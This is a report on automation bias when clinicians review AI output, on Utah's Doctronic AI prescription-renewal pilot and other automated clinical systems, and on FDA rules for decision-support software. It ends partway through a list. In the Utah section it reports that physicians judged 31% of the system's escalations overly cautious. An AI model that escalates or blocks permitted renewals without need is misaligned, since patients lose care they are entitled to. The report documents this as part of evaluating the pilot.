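*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali et al., 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomized trial with ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

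Physicians given error-free LLM recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores average all six cases, although the flawed recommendations contained errors in only three. If the whole drop came from those three cases, it averaged about 28 points across them. The trial had no group without an LLM, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

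In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine American states to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. Each clinician treated three patients alone and then six with a conventional prediction model that scored the likelihood of each cause. For the conditions that the model tended to get wrong, treatment accuracy was 62% without AI and 50% when clinicians saw its predictions. Both kinds of error increased. Tiredness may explain some of the drop, because the cases with AI always came second.

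*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effects, an older study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. They told 27 radiologists that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, as a hospital would also see from a good system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

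Other studies found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI estimate. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so this isn't the rate at which they accepted wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates worse. In a dermatology study with nearly 800 participants, experienced primary care physicians kept their accuracy when the AI gave a wrong answer with a fluent explanation, while lay people's accuracy fell by about 21%. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university account of that study, reports that medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did.

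None of these experiments gives a detection rate that a hospital can apply to its own reviewers. The participants were mostly making diagnoses, which is harder than comparing five findings with a note. They also encountered errors far more often than a reviewer of a good system would. Finding a mistake in half of the cases gives people a reason to keep looking, but a reviewer who finds one in every fifty cases may stop.

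### When the system hands a case back

An escalation policy rests on the assumption that clinicians will treat the cases they receive as if no AI had been involved. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption by randomly assigning 134 of their clinicians to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to be wrong. Before starting, each of these clinicians had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

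| Treatment decisions | Clinician alone | Wrong prediction shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring to clinicians removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other causes. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test that difference formally.

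With a rule like NEXUS, the dangerous mistake is to treat a missing finding as reassuring. If the software shows "no neurological deficit, no intoxication, midline tenderness: unknown", the doctor may feel mildly reassured by the unknown. An escalation message that names the missing finding and includes a request for an examination might work better, but Jabbour and colleagues tested only the neutral wording.

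### Whether clinicians learn from a system's mistakes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn from outcomes that contradict an AI's suggestions. In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians with an average of 13 years' experience each treated 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity, but the drug worked equally well in both groups. In each, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians learned the outcome after every decision.

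The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. In the other experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not realise this.

The physicians probably missed the evidence because of how they used the drug. The average physician treated 89% of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and so saw only about three go untreated, too few to learn how many recover without the drug. The setting was artificial, since the physicians knew only each patient's label and had no reason to distrust it at the start. But rules that withhold tests produce the same gap in the evidence. When software wrongly clears a patient under NEXUS, no X-ray is taken that could show the fracture. The doctor who approved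 the output learns of the mistake only if the patient comes back and someone passes on the news.

### How much clinicians check, and what guidance asks of them

In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a large Romanian hospital about using tools such as ChatGPT to draft clinical documents. Of the 126 people in the analysis, 56 used such tools at least weekly. These users said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before putting them into the record. Almost two thirds (64.3%) had come across an error that could have affected a patient.

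Self-reports can't show how much users really checked or how many errors they caught, and people tend to overstate behaviour that their profession expects of them. The 64.3% includes only people who noticed an error, so a user who reads carelessly may report none. This complicates the survey's finding that users who trusted the tools more checked less. Trust may lead people to check less, but people who check less also see fewer errors, which gives them fewer reasons to lose trust.

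Official guidance relies heavily on human checking. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 English-language documents from regulators, governments and health systems that bear on AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations. Thirteen of them address scribes directly. The documents treat AI-written text as provisional until a clinician has reviewed it, a pattern Atiku calls the "drafting fiction". The guidance on scribes makes this review the main safeguard, but much of it doesn't specify how to do the review or how long it should take.

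The errors a reviewer is expected to notice also vary widely between documents. A Welsh health board warns of "does" turning into "does not", and an Australian commission warns of invented diagnoses and omitted treatment steps. A reader can catch an invented diagnosis by reading the note, but has to remember the consultation to notice an omission. An English testing report found errors in the summaries of every product it covered, and found that accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software. Ontario's privacy commissioner asks for software that flags unreviewed text and blocks its disclosure until someone reviews it.

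Atiku argues that without time, a suitable interface and evidence of review, calling the text a draft may mainly make clinicians accountable for errors the system helped create. One person did all the coding, and official documents don't show what hospitals do in practice. Still, a hospital could easily write the same kind of policy for an automated rule. Its reviewers would then be required to check without knowing which of the five forms of review was expected.

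### When review adds errors

Reviewers also change outputs that were correct. Suppose, as an illustration, that a system handles N cases and makes E errors, and that reviewers catch a share d of the errors and wrongly change a share f of the correct outputs. The number of errors left is:

E(1 − d) + (N − E)f

If an AI system makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, reviewers who catch 70% of them and wrongly change 1% of the 980 correct outputs leave about 16 errors (6 missed and 9.8 introduced). If they catch only 30%, they leave about 24 (14 missed and 9.8 introduced), which is more than with no review. At the same rate of wrong changes, reviewers break even when they catch 49% of the errors.

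| Errors before review | Left if reviewers catch 70% | Left if reviewers catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.5 | 44.5 |
| 20 | 15.8 | 23.8 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 13.5 |

The same reviewers who halve the number of errors from a poor system more than double the number from a very good one, because they also change some correct outputs to incorrect ones. If the system made only five errors, reviewers who caught all five would still introduce about ten.

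Counting errors gives them all equal weight, though some are more serious than others. If the 9.8 wrong changes all lead to unnecessary X-rays and the errors caught are missed neck injuries, a hospital might accept the review even at a catch rate of 30%. It would need to know whether its reviewers' mistakes tend to be unnecessary X-rays or missed injuries.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer of an LLM system called CORA with the passages it cited. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those 92 (34%), but they gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was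 right (10%). That left 128 errors, compared with 92 if they had accepted all of CORA's answers. AI can therefore make doctors more accurate even when their review adds more errors than it removes. These were exam-style questions on which CORA was more accurate than the physicians were alone, so the result is weak evidence about doctors checking findings they can see for themselves.

### Arguments for and against a reviewer

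The strongest reason to keep a reviewer is that the clinician may know something the record doesn't contain. A doctor who has watched a patient struggle to stay awake won't accept "normal alertness" from the software. Review also gives the patient a person who can explain the decision and change it. Trial evidence indicates that review can also work with LLM advice. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented content) in 6.5% of responses from an LLM called AMIE. Cardiologists overseeing AMIE identified most of the hallucinations, and together they produced fewer errors overall. The 6.5% includes only hallucinations the cardiologists noticed, so the true figure could be higher.

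Critics reply that adding a person often fails to improve on the AI. Medical Economics reports an analysis in which human checking significantly lowered performance where the AI alone was better than people. It also quotes a 2025 review of 52 studies that found no advantage for physician-AI teams over AI alone. One explanation is that people, especially highly trained experts, tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with an LLM and 74% without one. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

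That trial and the CORA study both used written questions or cases, which contain everything needed for the answer. This removes the doctor's main advantage, access to the patient. The results therefore count most against a reviewer who reads only the note the software reads.

Review also takes time. At one minute per case, 1,000 cases take almost 17 hours. In the illustration with a 70% catch rate, that is more than an hour for each error caught. Under this time pressure, reviewers may start approving outputs without reading them. The record will then name a doctor as the decision-maker, although the software made the decision. High agreement rates between physicians and a system, such as those from Utah's prescribing pilot, could result from either good outputs or inattentive reviewers.

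### Designing the review

*Recording a judgement before seeing the output* should keep the output from shaping the judgement. In the dermatology study that Columbia DBMI describes, physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Evidence on overall performance is less clear. In a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025), physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). An average like this can hide a difference in the cases where the AI is wrong, which are the ones that matter for review. Answering first also doesn't prevent automation bias. Physicians in the CORA study always answered first, but they still abandoned their answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where they were right and CORA was wrong.

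For NEXUS, the clinician could enter the five findings before seeing what the LLM extracted, and the software could flag only the differences for review. This would catch most extraction errors, but the clinician would still do most of the work that extraction was supposed to save. For a longer rule, a hospital might therefore limit this check to the findings that the LLM most often gets wrong.

*Showing the source passage beside each finding* makes checking faster, which may lead people to correct more errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. But a passage can make a wrong answer more convincing. When physicians in the CORA study had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought no cited passage supported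 CORA's answer, and in 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues caution that these numbers are small and that they didn't assign good and bad citations at random.

Showing reviewers a sentence from the patient's own note may be safer than showing them a textbook citation, because whether "no midline tenderness" supports the finding "absent" is a narrower question than whether a paragraph about a skin disease supports a diagnosis. The reviewer still needs the sentence's date and author, and the screen should make it obvious when no supporting sentence exists. None of these studies tested this kind of display for clinical rules.

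Explanations of the AI's reasoning have a weaker record. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that in an earlier trial by Jabbour and others, clinicians' accuracy with a biased model was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them. The difference was not statistically significant. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from such studies that explanations change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

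A randomized trial gives some support for warning reviewers about doubtful outputs. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating from three LLMs of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the benchmark figure. A green light could also make reviewers less careful, which would matter most when all the models misread the note in the same way.

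*Planting test errors* among real outputs would show a hospital what share of errors its reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. The whole interval is above the 49% needed to break even in the illustration, provided that reviewers wrongly change no more than 1% of correct outputs, which the hospital has to measure separately. The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones and be about as rare, or reviewers will look harder than usual. The software also has to withdraw each planted error before anyone acts on it, even if a reviewer has approved it. The trials in Pakistan used planted errors to measure automation bias, but they didn't test whether planting them in routine work keeps reviewers alert.

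## Trials of automated clinical decisions in practice

A few automated systems already make or prepare decisions about real patients. The most closely watched is in Utah, where the company Doctronic has used an AI system since January 2026 to decide whether to renew prescriptions. Physicians approve each renewal for now, but the plan is to phase out this step.

Renewing a prescription follows a protocol rather than a clinical decision rule. Doctronic's system works through a list of checks that doesn't diagnose anything or predict an outcome, and the list has no published sensitivity like that of NEXUS. The pilot is still relevant because the system has to gather findings, detect when one is missing, and either act or escalate.

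### How a renewal works

Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, describes the process:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The system matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks them against Surescripts, a network that pharmacies and prescribers use to share medication histories. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the system escalates the case to a physician.
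3. The system asks about eight things: the exact drug and dose, the reason for taking it, how well it works, side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent changes in health (including any laboratory tests that are due), allergies, and symptoms.
4. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to the pharmacy, or it escalates.

The system must also escalate when a case falls outside the guidelines, when information conflicts, or when the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The system can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

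This design avoids having to select a rule, because the patient names the drug. It also depends little on extracting findings from clinical notes, since the patient supplies most of them. But no clinician has examined the patient, and the system never receives any fact the patient leaves out. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, raised this concern in May.

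About 190 drugs are eligible, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, as well as contraceptives and some blood thinners. The exclusions are controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to a 6 May memorandum by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026).

### Three phases of review

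The agreement reduces physicians' involvement as the number of patients grows. The last column applies Liu and Liu's scale of delegation.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | A2 |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | A3 |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | A3 |

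The system crosses the delegation boundary when phase two starts. Physicians still read every decision, but the patient may already have the pills by the time they do. Late review is more useful here than it would be for NEXUS, because a physician who finds a mistake can phone a patient who has taken a few doses of a familiar drug. With NEXUS, a patient whose neck fracture was missed may already have been injured further.

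Some review continues in phase three, but physicians will not look at most patients' renewals. The agreement specifies what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no threshold for moving to the next phase.

Published accounts of the phases conflict. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would be far more cases than the agreement requires. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, which would be far fewer than required. The state's April letter to its medical board matches the signed agreement, which the Office's director can amend in writing.

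The pilot was still in phase one in August 2026, seven months after its launch. A July Associated Press report, relayed in The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, indicated that Doctronic expected to stop using physician review soon. The agreement covered 12 months from October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to a year. In November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state had kept the pilot going but did not mention a move to phase two.

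### The first five months of data

Utah published results from the first five months in May. The right-hand column converts the percentages into cases per 100 requests.

| Result | Share | Per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 72% | 72 |
| Physician agreed | 91% of those | 66 |
| Physician wanted more information | 9% of those | 6 |
| System escalated | 28% | 28 |
| Physician agreed with escalating | 69% of those | 19 |
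| Physician found it overly cautious | 31% of those | 9 |

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that when physicians didn't accept a recommended renewal, they wanted more information, such as a confirmatory laboratory result. The system's reasons for escalating cases included complications and the need for new laboratory work. The disagreements were therefore mostly about whether the system had enough information.

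A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. At least one of the two considered renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals, which implies that the second physician agreed with the system in about two thirds of the disputed cases. But consulting a second physician only after an objection can raise the agreement rate and cannot lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved renewals and independently objected to 9% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 83% of the total.

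The 91% figure has other weaknesses as a measure of safety. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they were approving recommendations the system had already made, a situation that produces automation bias. They also judged each case on the information the system had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay, the physician and the system could agree on a renewal that was wrong.

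Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget reports the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Phase one was meant to cover 250 patients and was still running three months after the data appeared, so the percentages probably come from a few hundred requests at most. Even 250 patients would be too few to rule out rare but serious errors.

An earlier update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months of the pilot. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the Office. Doctronic had rated the cases in which its system and its clinicians disagreed, and none exceeded "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, but the Office concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.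 The absence of serious incidents is reassuring about the pilot as it then ran, with a physician approving every renewal, but it is little evidence about the safety of phase two.

There was also no robust evidence of benefit, because the state had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised to track whether patients get and take their medicines on time, along with safety, satisfaction and cost. The agreement doesn't provide for a comparison group of patients who renew in the usual way, so a good result on any of these would be hard to attribute to the AI system.

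By August the Office had begun an independent review of the interactions. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, given how often physicians found it too cautious. The Office said it was in no hurry for that change. Retuning would weaken the evidence collected so far, because the physicians' agreement rate was measured on the system before retuning.

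The evidence from before the launch was even weaker. In its proposal, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its system's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis agreed in 81%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. The patients had new complaints, so the study didn't test whether the system can tell when a long-standing prescription has become unsafe.

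### A dispensing record or a full health record

The sharpest disagreement about the pilot is over what patient information the system can access. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but it doesn't reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses, reactions to earlier drugs, or a hospital doctor's decision to stop a medicine. The Office's May memorandum calls the full health record "a clinical narrative" and the Surescripts data "a fill record".

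The memorandum considers whether Utah should require access to the full record, and sets out three options:

- **Option A** would allow an AI renewal only if Doctronic can retrieve the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient accepts a free video appointment from which Doctronic can start a record of its own.
- **Option B** would require Doctronic to recommend one of these steps on the first or second visit, and to record the reason if the patient declines.
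- **Option C** would leave the pilot unchanged.

The Office recommends B. It argues that ordinary renewals also rest on incomplete information. Covering doctors approve long queues of requests with limited individual review, telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never met, and Utah lets pharmacists give an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. It also argues that a strict requirement could shut out the people whom the pilot might help most, since by one estimate 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Finally, the Office expects patients' reasons for declining to be useful evidence for later policy.

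In the memorandum, the Office acknowledges that its comparison has limits. An emergency doctor without the patient's record can still examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. The Office concedes that past results matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It also admits that precise national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited, so the human standard in its argument is largely unmeasured.

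The drug list doesn't support the memorandum's further argument that it already excludes the medicines for which a full record would matter most. The list includes metformin, several statins and several SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. Yet the memorandum gives kidney function for patients on metformin and liver tests for patients on statins as examples of useful laboratory results, and it notes that a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder matters for a patient on an SSRI. The Office's case is stronger if it rests on access and on the small harm that one more month of most of these drugs is likely to do.

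The same memorandum proposes tighter limits for some of the riskier drugs, in response to public comments by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards:

| Drug | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove it from the list, along with similar drugs |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and planned procedures before every refill, and escalate after any positive answer. Limit the first supply to 30 days. Require a physician visit at about day 90, physician review twice a year after that, and current laboratory values on file |
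| Corticosteroids such as prednisone and methylprednisolone | Never renew a short tapering course automatically. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test of salts and kidney function within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 |

For the blood thinners and chlorthalidone, these limits go further than Option B. Patients can answer a question about bruising, but they usually can't report their kidney function, and Surescripts doesn't reliably supply it. Doctronic would need laboratory results before it could keep renewing these drugs. The Office recommends optional access to records in general, but proposes that missing results should stop the system from acting for the drugs it worries about most.

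The state has since removed some drugs. HealthDay reports that it removed two, while The Insider reports several, including one for abnormal heart rhythms.

### Objections and the state's replies

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill calls for a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

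The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that a physician was approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the system's questions cover the same points a physician would assess. It also notes that the board's role is advisory and invites the board to examine the pilot's data. In May the board unanimously ratified its letter and voted to hold a separate meeting with the Office about how to regulate such pilots. The two bodies have since formed a joint working group.

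The reply about physician approval addresses the board's concern only for phase one, because the board was objecting to a program designed to remove that approval. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, made the same point about pilots of this kind, warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". However, the board's description of what happens at each refill describes good practice. If many doctors renew prescriptions with a glance, a system that asks eight sets of questions every time could be an improvement. Settling this would require comparing errors in AI renewals with errors in ordinary ones, using the patient's full record to judge both.

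Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, assessed the pilot less one-sidedly in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum. She thought it had meaningful safeguards and that the shortage of doctors justified taking it seriously. But she found little evidence of how well the system performs and no plan for an independent evaluation, and she questioned who would be accountable for errors. She also noted that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, so easier renewals could mean less preventive care. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she described most of the eligible drugs as low risk but warned of "scope creep", in which accepting one use of AI quickly leads to much wider use.

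The state has acted on part of this. It published summary data and started the independent review. Slides that the State of Utah prepared for the medical board list Mello as a member of its healthcare AI advisory group. The possible loss of check-ups remains unmeasured, although limits on how many times a patient can renew should reduce it. Whether federal law permits the pilot is a separate question. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

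#### New pilots since October 2026

Utah approved three more healthcare pilots in October 2026, and one of them, from Nolla Health, goes further than renewals. Patients photograph their face and enter their medical history. The software grades the acne from clear to severe, weighs the grade against the patient's health details, and prescribes one of eight creams or gels. This is closer to a clinical decision rule than anything Doctronic does, because it turns a few findings into a grade and the grade into a treatment. HealthDay reports that a physician will approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients, review those for the next 400 weekly after the system has sent them, and then check at least 10% each month. Nolla met with the licensing board before Utah approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

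The other two pilots are a second renewal system from August AI and pelvic floor exercise plans from Expect Fitness. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), August AI's system is limited to stable adults, and prescribers will at first review refills in advance. Both companies need written approval from the regulators before they reduce human oversight. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that third-party evaluators will help oversee the expanded program, and that two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, have signed agreements to test AI tools and report their findings.

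### Rules built into electronic records

Intermountain had already run one of the best-known trials of automated rules, testing a system that leaves the decision to a clinician. Its pneumonia tool, ePNa, uses findings from an emergency patient's electronic record to estimate how severe the illness is and to recommend whether to admit the patient, which tests to run and which antibiotics to give. The software can't place orders by itself.

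*A Pragmatic, Stepped-Wedge, Cluster-controlled Clinical Trial of Real-Time Pneumonia Clinical Decision Support* (Dean, Vines and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of ePNa at 16 community hospitals, which received the tool in groups, two months apart. Hospitals still waiting for the tool served as a comparison for those that already had it. The study included 6,848 adults with pneumonia over three years.

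| Outcome | Before ePNa | After ePNa |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days, unadjusted | 8.6% | 4.8% |
| Antibiotics in line with ePNa's advice | 83.5% | 90.2% |
| Sent home from the emergency department | 29.2% | 46.9% |
| Admitted within 7 days after being sent home | 5.2% | 6.1% |

After adjustment for severity of illness, the odds ratio for death was 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.79). The unadjusted figures give an odds ratio of about 0.54, so part of the raw improvement apparently came from differences between the patients. The adjustment may not have removed all of those differences. The researchers identified patients by their discharge diagnosis, so if the tool led doctors to diagnose more mild cases, mortality would have fallen even without better treatment.

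Clinicians used ePNa for only 67% of eligible patients. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering advice that doctors could ignore, and some of the benefit may have come from doctors knowing when to ignore it. An unattended version would apply the recommendation to every eligible patient, including those for whom doctors rejected it or never opened the tool, and the trial can't show what would happen to those patients.

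In an earlier randomized trial, *Efficacy of an Evidence-Based Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care Practices*, McGinn, McCullagh and colleagues (2013) tested two short rules, one for strep throat and one for pneumonia. They randomly gave some clinicians a version of the record that offered the relevant rule during the visit. The clinician entered the findings, and the software calculated the risk and suggested orders. Clinicians with the tool completed it in 57.5% of visits and were less likely to prescribe antibiotics (relative risk 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.92). This is good evidence that building a rule into the record can change what doctors do. The trial did not test automated extraction of findings, because people who had seen the patient supplied all of them.

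### Eye screening without a clinician's reading

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness, has been automated further. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to give a result without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph both eyes. The software then refers the patient to an eye specialist, advises another screening in a year, or reports that the images are too poor to use.

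The authorisation rested on a trial with fixed targets. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The developers couldn't change the software during the trial. An independent reading centre determined the correct diagnoses from more detailed images than the software received. The targets were sensitivity above 85% and specificity above 82.5%. Among the 819 participants analysed, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The software gave a result for 96.1% of those whom the reading centre could assess.

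A sensitivity of 87.2% means the software misses about one affected person in eight, far more than NEXUS misses. This is acceptable largely because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so the next yearly screening can catch many of the missed cases, and because a specialist examines everyone the software refers. Patients wrongly cleared by NEXUS have no routine later screening. Many people with diabetes also skip eye examinations, so the realistic alternative to the software is often no screening.

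*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of 164 patients aged 8 to 21. The trial assigned them either to an AI eye examination during their diabetes appointment or to a referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, 100% of the AI group and 22% of the referral group had completed an eye examination. Of the 25 patients with an abnormal AI result, 16 then saw an eye doctor. The trial was too small and short to show whether the software prevents loss of sight.

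The FDA has since authorised at least two other products, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, for the same task. All three are narrower than the LLM systems described earlier. Each analyses a standard kind of image taken for the purpose, addresses a single question, and can return no result if the image is poor.

### What remains untested

Each of these systems automates some of the steps of applying a rule and leaves the rest to people or to a fixed design.

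| System | What starts it | Where the findings come from | Who acts | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, phase one | The patient's request for a named drug | Patient's answers, photographs, Surescripts | Physician approves each renewal | Agreement with the company's physicians |
| ePNa | Possible pneumonia in the emergency department | Electronic record | Clinician | Deaths and treatment at 16 hospitals |
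| Rules for strep throat and pneumonia | A visit for a matching complaint | Clinician | Clinician | Randomized trial of prescribing |
| LumineticsCore | A screening appointment | Photographs taken for the purpose | Software gives the result, and staff make any referral | Accuracy against a reading centre, randomized trial of access |

None of them tests an LLM that selects among many clinical decision rules, extracts the findings from ordinary notes, and acts alone. Each of these designs avoids problems that such a system would face. Doctronic's doesn't have to choose a rule, and LumineticsCore avoids the problem of deciding what it means when a doctor's notes don't mention a finding. A hospital also can't use their separate successes to estimate how well the whole system would perform, because a wrongly selected rule changes which findings matter, and a missing finding can make the wrong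 rule appear to fit.

The evidence is also strongest where the software has the least freedom. The trial that measured deaths tested advice that doctors could ignore, and the system authorised to work without a clinician's reading answers one question about one kind of image. Of the systems in the table, only Doctronic's uses generative AI to question patients and recommend treatment, and its published results so far measure agreement with its own reviewers. The eye screening trial is a closer model for a hospital that wanted to run NEXUS unattended, with one rule, findings collected for the purpose, fixed accuracy targets, and an independent test of every patient's true condition.

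## What regulators allow

A hospital that built an unattended version of NEXUS in this way would also need to know whether it could legally run it. In the United States, that depends mainly on whether the software is a medical device. It is one if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and most devices that influence serious decisions need FDA authorisation before they go on the market. Congress has exempted some software that advises clinicians.

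### The American exemption for decision support

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Its current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. Software falls outside device law only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiogram (ECG) machine.
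2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional (HCP), or gives one recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
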